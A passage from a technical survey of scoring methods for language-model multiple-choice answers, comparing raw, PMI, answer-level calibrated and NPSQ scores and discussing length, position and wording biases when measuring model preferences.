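For generated answers, the method corrects only the first token. Zhao and colleagues justify this by noting that the rest of the answer was highly predictable in their tasks. Long multiple-choice options often share their first token or differ mainly in later tokens, so the whole string needs correcting.

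### Answer-level calibration

Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, found that correcting single tokens worked badly on such options. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model from 37.2% to 27.4%. *Answer-level calibration* instead subtracts the baseline score of the whole answer, multiplied by a weight *g* that the software computes for each question:

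$$s(y \mid x) - g(x)\,b(y)$$

The method runs the model on the question and on a neutral prompt, then compares the two probability distributions for the next token over the whole vocabulary. The weight *g* measures how similar they are. If the question doesn't change the distribution, *g* is 1 and the method subtracts the full baseline. If the distributions have no token in common, *g* is 0 and the raw score remains. The method requires no labelled data.

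Kumar tried two measures of similarity. With *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ as the probabilities of token *i* after the question and after the neutral prompt, they are:

$$g_{\text{overlap}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \qquad g_{\text{BC}} = \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The first is the probability that the two distributions share, or their overlap, and the second is their Bhattacharyya coefficient. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens might have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the question and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 after the neutral prompt. The overlap is then 0.4 and the coefficient is 0.73. If the bath question had these values, the overlap would be below 5/11 and leave "Cup" ahead, while the coefficient would be above it and put "Whirlpool bath" first. The coefficient is never smaller than the overlap, so using it as the weight always subtracts at least as much.

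The table gives accuracies for the largest GPT-2 model, tested without solved examples. In PIQA, the model must choose which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.

| Test | Raw | PMI | Weighted by overlap | Weighted by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 37.2 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 49.7 |
| COPA | 74.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 80.0 |
| ARC, harder part | 27.8 | 33.1 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
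| ARC, easier part | 58.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| PIQA | 70.7 | 60.0 | 71.6 | 70.8 |

Weighting by the coefficient kept the gains from full subtraction and avoided most of the losses. To find the source of the losses, Kumar split the questions by whether the correct option had the highest or the lowest baseline score. The next table shows the model's accuracy on each group.

| Test | Baseline score of the correct option | Questions | Raw | PMI | Weighted by coefficient |
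|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Highest | 1,195 | 94.3 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| PIQA | Lowest | 643 | 26.8 | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| ARC, easier part | Highest | 183 | 83.1 | 36.6 | 55.7 |
| ARC, easier part | Lowest | 109 | 23.9 | 73.4 | 54.1 |
| ARC, harder part | Highest | 64 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 39.1 |
| ARC, harder part | Lowest | 86 | 4.7 | 48.8 | 31.4 |

Raw scoring does far better than PMI scoring when the correct option is common, and far worse when it is rare. On the harder part of ARC, PMI scoring chose the correct option only 18.8% of the time when that option was common, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Only 64 questions fall in that group, but the same pattern appears on all three tests.

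PIQA also helps separate over-correction from the loss of an informative prior. The option with the higher baseline score was correct for 65% of its questions, so PMI loses some accuracy by discarding that information. If that share had been 50%, accuracy would have been 60.5% for raw scoring, 62.4% for full subtraction (PMI) and 66.4% for partial subtraction (the weighted score). Partial subtraction would still have done best, most likely because the model's baseline scores are inaccurate.

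Kumar's reason for lowering the weight after an informative question is less convincing. Kumar argues that a model with a useful context relies less on how common an answer is. But by Bayes' rule, the conditional score includes the answer's full unconditional log-probability whatever the question is. The weight also depends only on the first-token distribution, which could change greatly when a question calls for a number instead of a name, without helping the model choose between two numbers. Answer-level calibration is best regarded as a rule of thumb that worked on GPT-2 models with up to 1.6 billion parameters.

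### Dividing by the baseline score

Cho and colleagues address the ceiling directly. They argue that a fair score should be equal for all options when there is no question, and should have the same maximum for every option. The PMI score meets only the first requirement. They therefore divide it by its own ceiling:

$$\text{NPSQ}(x, y) = \frac{s(y \mid x) - b(y)}{-b(y)} = 1 - \frac{s(y \mid x)}{b(y)}$$

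They call the result ANPMI, and *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* uses the same score under the name NPSQ. "Cup" gets 1/8 = 0.125 and "Whirlpool bath" gets 7/19 = 0.368. These scores are the fraction of each answer's surprisal that the question removes. The second form of the equation shows that NPSQ ranks answers by a ratio of two logarithms, the conditional score divided by the baseline score. This ratio is 7/8 for "Cup" and 12/19 for "Whirlpool bath", and "Whirlpool bath" ranks higher because its ratio is smaller.

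NPSQ also turns out to be a form of partial subtraction whose weight adjusts itself. To find whether a rare answer *r* beats a common answer *c*, let *k* be the ratio for the common one, *s*(*c* | *x*)/*b*(*c*). Then *r* has the higher NPSQ exactly when

$$s(r \mid x) - k\,b(r) > s(c \mid x) - k\,b(c)$$

because the right-hand side is zero by the definition of *k*. In the bath question, *k* is 0.875, so the method subtracts most of the baseline and "Whirlpool bath" wins. In the tea question, the conditional score of "Cup" is −2 and its baseline score is −8, so *k* is only 0.25. "Cup" then beats "Cup holder" by 0.75 to 0.73. NPSQ therefore gives the right answer to both questions, which no fixed weight could do. When the common answer is nearly certain, *k* is close to 0 and NPSQ ranks the pair almost as raw scoring would. When the question barely affects the common answer, *k* is close to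 1 and NPSQ behaves like PMI.

Dividing still leaves the score sensitive to a bad baseline. In the bath question, "Whirlpool bath" loses its lead under NPSQ if its baseline score rises from −19 to about −13.7, a slightly smaller rise than it takes under PMI.

The score also gives odd results when a question makes every option less probable. If "Yes" falls from −1 to −2, its NPSQ is −1. If "It depends on the weather" falls from −15 to −18, its NPSQ is −0.2, so it ranks higher even though its log-probability fell three times as far. NPSQ has the same maximum for every option but no minimum, and the scores of very common answers can drop far below zero. Cho and colleagues mention another limitation, which is that a model that fully understands the question may barely change the score of an answer that is already very probable.

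### How often the options decide

Cho and colleagues also measure how often the wording of the options matters more than the question. They take the two options with the highest conditional scores and split the gap between them into the difference in baseline scores and the difference in PMI scores. If the baseline difference is larger, they count the decision as driven mainly by the options. In the running example, "Cup" leads by 5 points because its baseline score is 11 points higher and its PMI score is 6 points lower, so the decision counts as driven mainly by the options.

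*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* calls this tendency *choice sensitivity* and finds it in 20% to 60% of decisions. *ANPMI* reports a wider range. For Mistral 7B, the share was 7.8% on the science test SciQ, 37.4% on the harder part of ARC and 64.3% on PIQA. For Gemma 7B, it reached 80.6% on PIQA.

These figures are not the share of answers that a correction would change. Suppose one option leads by 5 points, of which 3 come from the baseline and 2 from the question. The test counts this decision as driven by the options, but PMI scoring would choose the same option. The subtraction reverses the order of the top two only if the second option has the higher PMI. If the baseline and PMI differences were independent and equally spread out, the baseline difference would be larger in half of all decisions, so zero is the wrong benchmark for these figures.

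### Adding an irrelevant option

A more direct test adds an option that has nothing to do with the question. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* added "Hello, everyone." to HellaSwag, where it had the highest raw score on 93.19% of the questions but the highest NPSQ score on less than 0.17%. *ANPMI* added "Hi" to three tests, which changed the option with the highest raw score on about 95% of the questions in HellaSwag, 19% to 25% in the easier part of ARC, and 0.8% to 2.2% in SciQ. HellaSwag's options are long sentence endings, so a short greeting has a large advantage there.

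The experiment is strong evidence against using raw scores to compare options of very different lengths, but only weak evidence that NPSQ is better than PMI. NPSQ divides the PMI score by a positive number, so the two scores always have the same sign. Both methods therefore reject the greeting if the question makes it less probable and makes at least one real option more probable.

Another test in *ANPMI* removes the question. Raw scoring with Mistral 7B still got 46.2% on HellaSwag and 71.7% on PIQA, well above chance. PMI and NPSQ necessarily gave every option a score of zero, because without a question the conditional and baseline scores are the same number. The software then picked the first option each time, so both methods scored 0% on SciQ, where the correct option is always last. The test therefore can't measure how well either method isolates the effect of the question when there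 is one.

### NPSQ against plain PMI

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* compares NPSQ only with raw and length-normalised scores, so it can't show whether dividing works better than subtracting. *ANPMI* does report results for plain PMI, using three instruction-tuned models on eight tests. The table gives the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

| Test | Raw | Per character | PMI | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
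| HellaSwag | 59.1 | 79.3 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| PIQA | 80.1 | 81.0 | 68.6 | 77.7 |
| ARC, easier part | 81.8 | 79.6 | 68.1 | 81.0 |
| ARC, harder part | 51.3 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
| SciQ | 96.6 | 96.1 | 92.2 | 97.4 |
| MMLU, letters | 67.7 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 67.8 |

NPSQ was more accurate than PMI in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and more accurate than raw scoring in 19. Dividing by the ceiling recovered most of the accuracy that the subtraction had lost on the easier part of ARC. On MMLU, it also spread choices more evenly across the answer letters, raising the share of "A" choices from 12.4% to 18.0%. Per-character scoring was still more accurate on HellaSwag and PIQA for all three models.

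The comparison used an empty baseline, so some of NPSQ's advantage over PMI might disappear with a better baseline prompt, such as "Answer:".

Besides higher accuracy, Cho and colleagues claim that their score better measures whether a model understands the question, and they point out that a biased score can sometimes be more accurate by luck. But they have no separate measure of understanding to compare it with. Their case rests on the two requirements, and the second is open to dispute. A question that makes a very rare answer almost certain provides more evidence than one that makes a common answer almost certain. PMI reflects that difference, while NPSQ gives both answers nearly the same score.

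### Cloze and listed options again

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* reports that removing the part of the score that comes from the options raises accuracy in the cloze format and lowers it when the prompt lists the options. The effect depends on how often this part favors the correct option. In the cloze format, this part mostly reflects the options' length and frequency, which often have little to do with which one is correct.

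A list of options, by contrast, can contain clues to the right answer, as in the earlier example of three fruits and a planet. Cho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, who found that models can answer some questions from the options alone. Removing such clues should lower accuracy.

Whether the correction helps depends on more than the prompt format. *ANPMI* reports opposite results for Mistral 7B on two tests that use the cloze format. On the harder part of ARC, the model had 22.7% accuracy without the question, about the level of guessing, and switching from raw scores to NPSQ raised its accuracy with the question by 6.5 points. On PIQA, where it scored 71.7% without the question, the same switch lowered its accuracy by 4 points. On LogiQA, a logic test whose prompt lists the options, NPSQ raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points across the three models. With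 only 651 questions and accuracies between 25% and 34%, those gains could be noise, but none of the models showed the loss that *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* reports for listed options.

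## What the corrected score says about a model's preferences

An evaluator can check whether a correction raises accuracy on a benchmark, but questions about values and tastes usually have no right answer to check against. If a model ranks honesty above tact under one scoring rule and below it under another, a researcher has to decide what "prefers" means before choosing between the rules.

### Two meanings of preference

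A model's preference can mean what it tends to say in a given context. If a chatbot is 20 times as likely to recommend honesty as a white lie, it prefers honesty in this sense, and the conditional scores measure how strongly. A preference can also mean what the context makes the model more inclined to say, compared with a neutral prompt. The PMI score measures that. Rearranging its definition connects the two:

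$$s(y \mid x) = b(y) + \text{PMI}(x, y)$$

The baseline score reflects how common the words are, but also any view the model expresses regardless of topic, so subtracting this score removes both.

Suppose a user writes, "My friend asked if I like her new haircut, and I don't. What should I say?" The table shows the scores that two invented models give to two replies. They are identical except that Model B gives the honest reply 5 extra points in every context, because its developers trained it to value honesty.

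| | "Tell her the truth." | "Tell her you like it." | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, conditional score | −13 | −11 | The lie |
| Model A, baseline score | −13.2 | −14 | The truth |
| Model B, conditional score | −8 | −11 | The truth |
| Model B, baseline score | −8.2 | −14 | The truth |
| PMI score, both models | 0.2 | 3 | The lie |

Model A is about 7 times as likely to suggest the lie as the truth, and Model B is about 20 times as likely to suggest the truth as the lie. Their PMI scores are identical because Model B's 5 extra points appear in both runs and cancel. A PMI score near zero can therefore mean that the model has no leaning towards an answer, or that it has the same leaning with and without the question, as when a model recommends honesty in both cases.

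Whether this loss matters depends on the purpose. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) describes each model by its PMI scores on many pairs of prompts and responses, because the subtraction puts more emphasis on how responses depend on prompts, which makes sense for comparing how models react to them. In a study of whether training made a chatbot more honest, the same subtraction could remove the effect being studied, so comparing the chatbot with its starting model would be better.

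We can't tell from Model B's scores alone how much of the honest reply's baseline lead of 5.8 points comes from the model's training and how much from common wording. For a base model, the two are hard to separate even in principle. If its training text contains a lot of honest advice because people value honesty, the phrase's frequency and the leaning towards honesty have the same source. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes a distribution over text completions, which estimates how often each continuation occurs, from a distribution over responses, which is used to pick the best answer. A high conditional score from a base model is evidence about the first distribution.

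A claim that a model always favours something also needs evidence from several contexts, not just one neutral prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models rank countries differently depending on their deployment context. A leaning that appears after "Answer:" may be absent when the same model acts as a travel agent or a tutor.

### How length survives the subtraction

The subtraction removes context-independent leanings that a researcher may want to keep. It also leaves in several unwanted biases, including length bias and the inflated scores of rare answers.

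The PMI score adds up each token's gain in natural log-probability. If a question raises each token of a ten-token answer by 0.3, the answer gains 3. A one-token answer that gains 2 ranks lower, even though the question made it 7.4 times as probable and made each token of the longer answer only 1.35 times as probable.

Small gains on every token are common, because a question makes most text on its topic more probable. Liu and Chu measured this with opinion statements based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They put a statement in the prompt and scored another that took the opposite side of the issue. The opposite statement also became more probable, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points per token in the smallest models of four families and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. At 0.9 points per token, being on topic adds 18 points to a 20-token answer and 9 to a 10-token answer,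 which gives the longer one a 9-point advantage. Conversely, a question that makes every token slightly less probable lowers a long answer's PMI score the most.

*MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which matches patients' accounts to diagnoses, divides both the conditional and the baseline score by the number of tokens. In the example above, the long answer would then score 0.3 and the short one 2. But averaging can hide a gain that falls on a single decisive word. If a question raises the score of "against" by 4 points in a ten-token sentence advising against an operation and leaves the other tokens unchanged, the total gain is 4 but the average is only 0.4. Writing answers of similar length avoids the choice between summing and averaging.

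### Longer descriptions of birds and dogs

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* deliberately varied the length of the answer options. Each question shows a picture of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish and offers four descriptions, one of which fits it. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions to produce four versions of each question, with all the options long, all short, only the correct one short, or only the correct one long. The 5,976 questions also come with and without the name of the species, breed, or aircraft or car model in each option.

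The models strongly favoured longer options. On birds without names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.9% when all the options were long, 26.6% when only the correct one was short and 93.4% when only the correct one was long. The figures were 71.2%, 45.2% and 92.8% for GPT-4o, and 65.3%, 54.5% and 80.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A long correct description contains more details to match with the picture, so part of the increase may come from better matching. But a long wrong description also contains more details that conflict with the picture, which should make it easier to reject, yet the models chose such descriptions more often.

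This is the opposite of the usual bias in summed log-probabilities, so it must have another cause. The researchers compared the probabilities of the option letters at each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The long wrong option had no advantage over the short correct one in the early layers, but it was ahead on average from layer 14 onwards. Because the letters are equally short, this advantage comes from how the model processes the descriptions rather than from summing more tokens.

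To apply PMI, the researchers subtracted each option's log-probability without the picture. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy.

| Test | Short option correct: uncorrected | Short option correct: PMI | Long option correct: uncorrected | Long option correct: PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no names | 26.6 | 46.5 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| Birds, with names | 50.7 | 69.1 | 93.9 | 75.7 |
| Dogs, no names | 33.2 | 48.5 | 90.8 | 73.5 |
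| Dogs, with names | 58.8 | 69.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 |

PMI raised accuracy by 11 to 20 points when the short option was correct and lowered it by 15 to 19 points when the long one was. These changes nearly cancel, so the average effect was between −2.0 and +0.5 points. The researchers therefore conclude that PMI doesn't solve the problem, which is fair if the aim is accuracy.

A study of preferences, though, should judge the correction by how much length alone changes the result, rather than by average accuracy. PMI reduced that effect a lot. The gap between the two conditions fell from 66.8 to 28.0 points on birds without names and from 43.2 to 6.6 points with names. Random noise could also have narrowed the gap, but it would have lowered the average accuracy. The 28-point gap that remains without names is still too large to ignore.

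Dividing by length also narrowed the gap, though less than PMI did. This is puzzling because dividing by length normally favours long options, so it should have widened the gap. The published formula may not match the one used in the experiments.

The length bias grew when the evidence was weaker. After the researchers blurred the bird pictures, the gap between the two conditions widened from 66.8 to 72.0 points in the uncorrected scores. The bias could also affect studies of preference, since a question about taste may give the model no evidence to offset the effect of an answer's length.

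### Credit for repeating the question

Models tend to repeat words that are already in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short text in front of a factual question and measured the probability of a word from that text as the answer. Without the added text, such words typically had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Adding it could raise those probabilities by a factor of 10 to 100, or 2.3 to 4.6 points. The probability rose even when the text was one random word, such as "Promotion".

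A baseline prompt without the question's words can't cancel the increase in score that a reply gets from repeating them. Suppose the question is "Should the city ban cars from the centre?" and the replies are "Ban cars." and "Keep the roads open." The question contains both words of the first reply, but the baseline prompt "Answer:" contains neither, so the PMI score counts the whole increase as an effect of the question. The conditional score includes the same increase, so the subtraction doesn't create the problem. In Liu and Chu's tests, factual statements gained an average of 2.0 points per token when the prompt already contained them, which is 20 points for a ten-token sentence.

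Some of the gain in score that words get from sharing a topic with the prompt is deserved, so a researcher can't simply remove all of it. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After Niu and colleagues added a sentence about the main language of Russia, the top continuations were related to Spanish, because the added sentence had made clear what kind of answer was expected.

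It is safer to compare answers that share the same words with the question, such as "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars". A researcher can also ask whether the city should keep the centre open to cars, and check whether the preferred policy stays the same.

### Leading questions

A question's phrasing can also push a model towards one answer. If a researcher asks "Surely you agree that the city should ban cars?" and subtracts a baseline computed with only "Answer:" as the prompt, the effect of "Surely you agree" stays in the PMI score. A baseline prompt that keeps that phrase but omits the part about cars would cancel the general push towards agreement, but not any push that depends on the topic.

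*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) had models judge short stories in several languages and varied which of two contrasting terms the question named. Switching the term changed 27% of judgments when the model chose a label and 8% when it wrote a free sentence. Fixed labels such as "yes" and "no" may therefore exaggerate how much a model's judgment depends on the question's wording.

Liu and Chu found large effects on written answers as well. They asked six models survey questions with and without a statement in the prompt that gave an opinion on a different question. Of the answers that opposed a view without a statement, 54.9% still opposed it after a supporting statement on the other question and 63.6% after an opposing one, so much of the change came from adding any statement at all. Some of the change may also be measurement error, because they used text similarity to decide which side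 each answer took.

### Swapping the order of the options

When a prompt lists the options, their positions affect the result. *STONIC* (2026), which compares several ways of measuring a model's values, found position effects in every case eligible for the test. These effects remain in the PMI score if the baseline prompt omits the list. Including the list in the baseline removes them only if they are equally strong with and without the question.

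Swapping the options is a more direct way to correct for their order. Suppose one option leads the other by *d* points because of its content, and being listed first adds *p* points to an option's score. The option leads by *d* + *p* when it comes first and by *d* − *p* when it comes second, so its average lead is *d*. With *d* = 1 and *p* = 3, the leads are 4 and −2. The model picks whichever option comes first, so its two choices look like a tie, but the average of the log-probability leads still shows a 1-point preference. This calculation assumes that being listed first adds the same amount to either option's score.

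A model that always picks the first option may be indifferent, or it may not be comparing the options at all. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which uses forced choices to infer how much models value different outcomes, averages over both orders and argues that such a model is indifferent. In one of its examples, GPT-4o always picked "A" when one of the options was a certain sum of money. When the sum was raised to $10,000 or lowered to $1,000, its choice no longer depended on the order, as we would expect if it had valued the original two options about equally. This is good evidence of indifference in GPT-4o. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates what models would pay for particular features, Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option. If a model does this whatever the price, there is no evidence that it compared the options, and averaging its choices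 would wrongly suggest that it values them all equally.

Forced choices can also produce a preference when the model would otherwise choose none of the options. In the study of long and short descriptions, the researchers removed the correct description from some questions and added "None of the above". On birds without names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option only 3.2% of the time. A model may just as rarely reject a list of values that doesn't include its usual answer.

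### Several wordings of each answer

Using several wordings per answer reduces the influence of any single phrase. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measures moral judgments by adding up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", doing the same for the four opposite words, and subtracting the logarithms of the two totals. It uses no option letters, so it avoids any preference for "A" or "B". It doesn't subtract a baseline, but a group of wordings *A* can have a PMI score too:

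$$\text{PMI}(x, A) = \log \sum_{y \in A} P(y \mid x) - \log \sum_{y \in A} P(y \mid u)$$

Adding up the probabilities of the listed wordings deals with competition between them, but the most probable wording dominates the total. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "Acceptable" has 0.001, "Acceptable" barely affects the total. The total therefore doesn't show whether the preference holds across wordings, so a researcher should also score each wording separately.

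Separate scores can also help distinguish a model's leaning from the frequency of a phrase. In the haircut example, "Tell her the truth" may have a high baseline score because it is a stock phrase. If rarer paraphrases like "Give her your candid opinion" also have higher baseline scores than equally unusual ways of recommending the lie, common wording is a less likely explanation.

The wording of the question matters in the same way. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) draws its questions at random from several rephrased versions and shuffles the options. This keeps any one phrasing from determining the average, but researchers also need to report the spread, because a preference that reverses with the phrasing may not show in the average.

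### Whether log-probabilities match what models write

Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025), in *Histoires Morales*, measured the same preference in two ways and got very different results. They used short stories in English and French, each with a moral and an immoral ending. In one, Todd is with friends when his parents call, and he can either answer and promise to call back later or ignore them and go to a bar.

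The first measure was perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises. With the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the moral version had lower perplexity in 46.25% of English stories. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this figure counts stories where the moral version had lower or higher perplexity, but it is close to half either way. When asked to choose between the two actions, which was the second measure, Mistral chose the moral one 93.78% of the time. In French, the figures were 49.34% and 83.59%.

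The results are compatible because the measures capture different things. Perplexity reflects what is likely to happen next in a story, and people in stories often ignore phone calls. The direct question is about what to choose. Subtracting a baseline would correct for how common each action is, but the corrected score would still treat the action as the next event in a story. Measuring what a model recommends requires a context that calls for a recommendation.

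Even then, it matters where in the reply a researcher reads the probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models' answers to survey questions don't match the probabilities of the first token in the reply. A chatbot may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token gives little information about its choice. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that token probabilities closely matched sampled actions under a strict format, in which nearly every sampled action followed directly from an inserted answer token. That match may not hold when the model can write freely.

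*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. The models predicted how people with given characteristics had answered questions about politics, so the study tests how stable each method is but doesn't measure the models' own views. The researchers reversed the order of the options and switched between their full text and labels such as "A", then measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

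| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| One valid option in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, first-token probabilities changed far more with the presentation than written answers did. The smallest models were unstable under every method. The third method also depends on the model's token probabilities, since the software only restricts which tokens the model can generate. This suggests that the problem with the first two methods comes mainly from the position at which they read the probabilities. None of the methods scores a full answer or subtracts a baseline, so the table doesn't show how PMI compares with them.

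Sampling answers also has drawbacks. It misses rare replies, since an answer with a conditional score of −12 would appear about once in 160,000 samples. Models refuse some questions. When Leteno and colleagues left out the moral norm, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer for an average of 100 English stories per run. Someone also has to classify the replies. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the log-probabilities of ratings from 1 to 5 alongside open-ended replies that GPT-4.1 sorts into five categories. In a check with two human annotators on 100 replies, exact agreement was 56%, and 95% of the ratings were within one category. For models without log-probabilities, the study estimates the ratings from ten samples, so the standard error for any one rating can be as high as 16 percentage points.

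Reliable measurements can also disagree because models respond differently to different tasks. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* reports that models support protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, in open-ended replies than in multiple-choice answers. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) finds a similar shift when models resolve concrete conflicts instead of rating general statements. They tended to give less priority to abstract values and more to personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. *STONIC* therefore treats rating a reply, choosing between replies and writing one as separate evidence, and warns against averaging them.

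Consistent preferences within one task also don't show that a model will act on them in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the forced choices of seven models in four areas, including religion and policy. The rankings predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But the preferences did not act as incentives when the models performed realistic writing tasks, according to the summary in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. A PMI score is further from behaviour than a forced choice is, because it leaves out part of what determines the reply. A researcher who wants to predict what a model will do in a task should observe it doing that task.

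### A procedure for reporting preferences

No single score covers both meanings of preference, so a study should publish enough numbers for readers to see which one supports its claim.

1. Write several wordings of each answer. Keep the answers similar in length and in how many words they share with the question.
2. Score every wording after the question and after at least two baseline prompts. One can be generic, and the other should keep everything except the point at issue.
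3. If the prompt lists the options, use both orders and keep the list in the baseline prompts.
4. Publish the conditional, baseline and PMI scores side by side.
5. Report the *flip share*, which is the percentage of questions whose top answer changes between two scoring rules, two baseline prompts or two sets of wordings.
6. Sample written replies to some of the questions and report how often they agree with each score.

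Here is step 4 for Model B and the haircut. The second baseline prompt is "My friend asked me something. What should I say?"

| | "Tell her the truth." | "Tell her you like it." | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional score | −8 | −11 | The truth |
| Baseline score, generic prompt | −8.2 | −14 | The truth |
| PMI score, generic prompt | 0.2 | 3 | The lie |
| Baseline score, request without the haircut | −8.5 | −11.2 | The truth |
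| PMI score, request without the haircut | 0.5 | 0.2 | The truth |

The conditional scores support the claim that Model B tends to recommend the truth here. The second PMI row shows that adding the haircut raised the lie's score by only 0.2 points, so almost all of the shift towards the lie in the first row came from asking for advice about a friend. A paper that published only the first row would mislead readers about the model's advice and make the haircut seem responsible for the shift.

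The flip share measures how often such disagreements occur across a study. In Huynh's clue-giving task, the flip shares for two pairs of scoring rules were 42.0% and 36.6%. A high flip share between conditional and PMI scores means baseline differences determine many of the results, whether those differences come from word frequency or from general leanings. A high share between two baseline prompts means the PMI ranking depends heavily on the researcher's choice of baseline prompt.

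Near-ties flip easily, so the study should report the share of questions on which the two rules pick different answers both with and without near-ties, meaning questions where the top two answers are less than about half a point apart under either rule. With 200 questions, a share of 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the share falls from 30% to 5% without the near-ties, the rules disagree mainly where the model had little preference. If it stays near 30%, the study's conclusions depend on the scoring rule.
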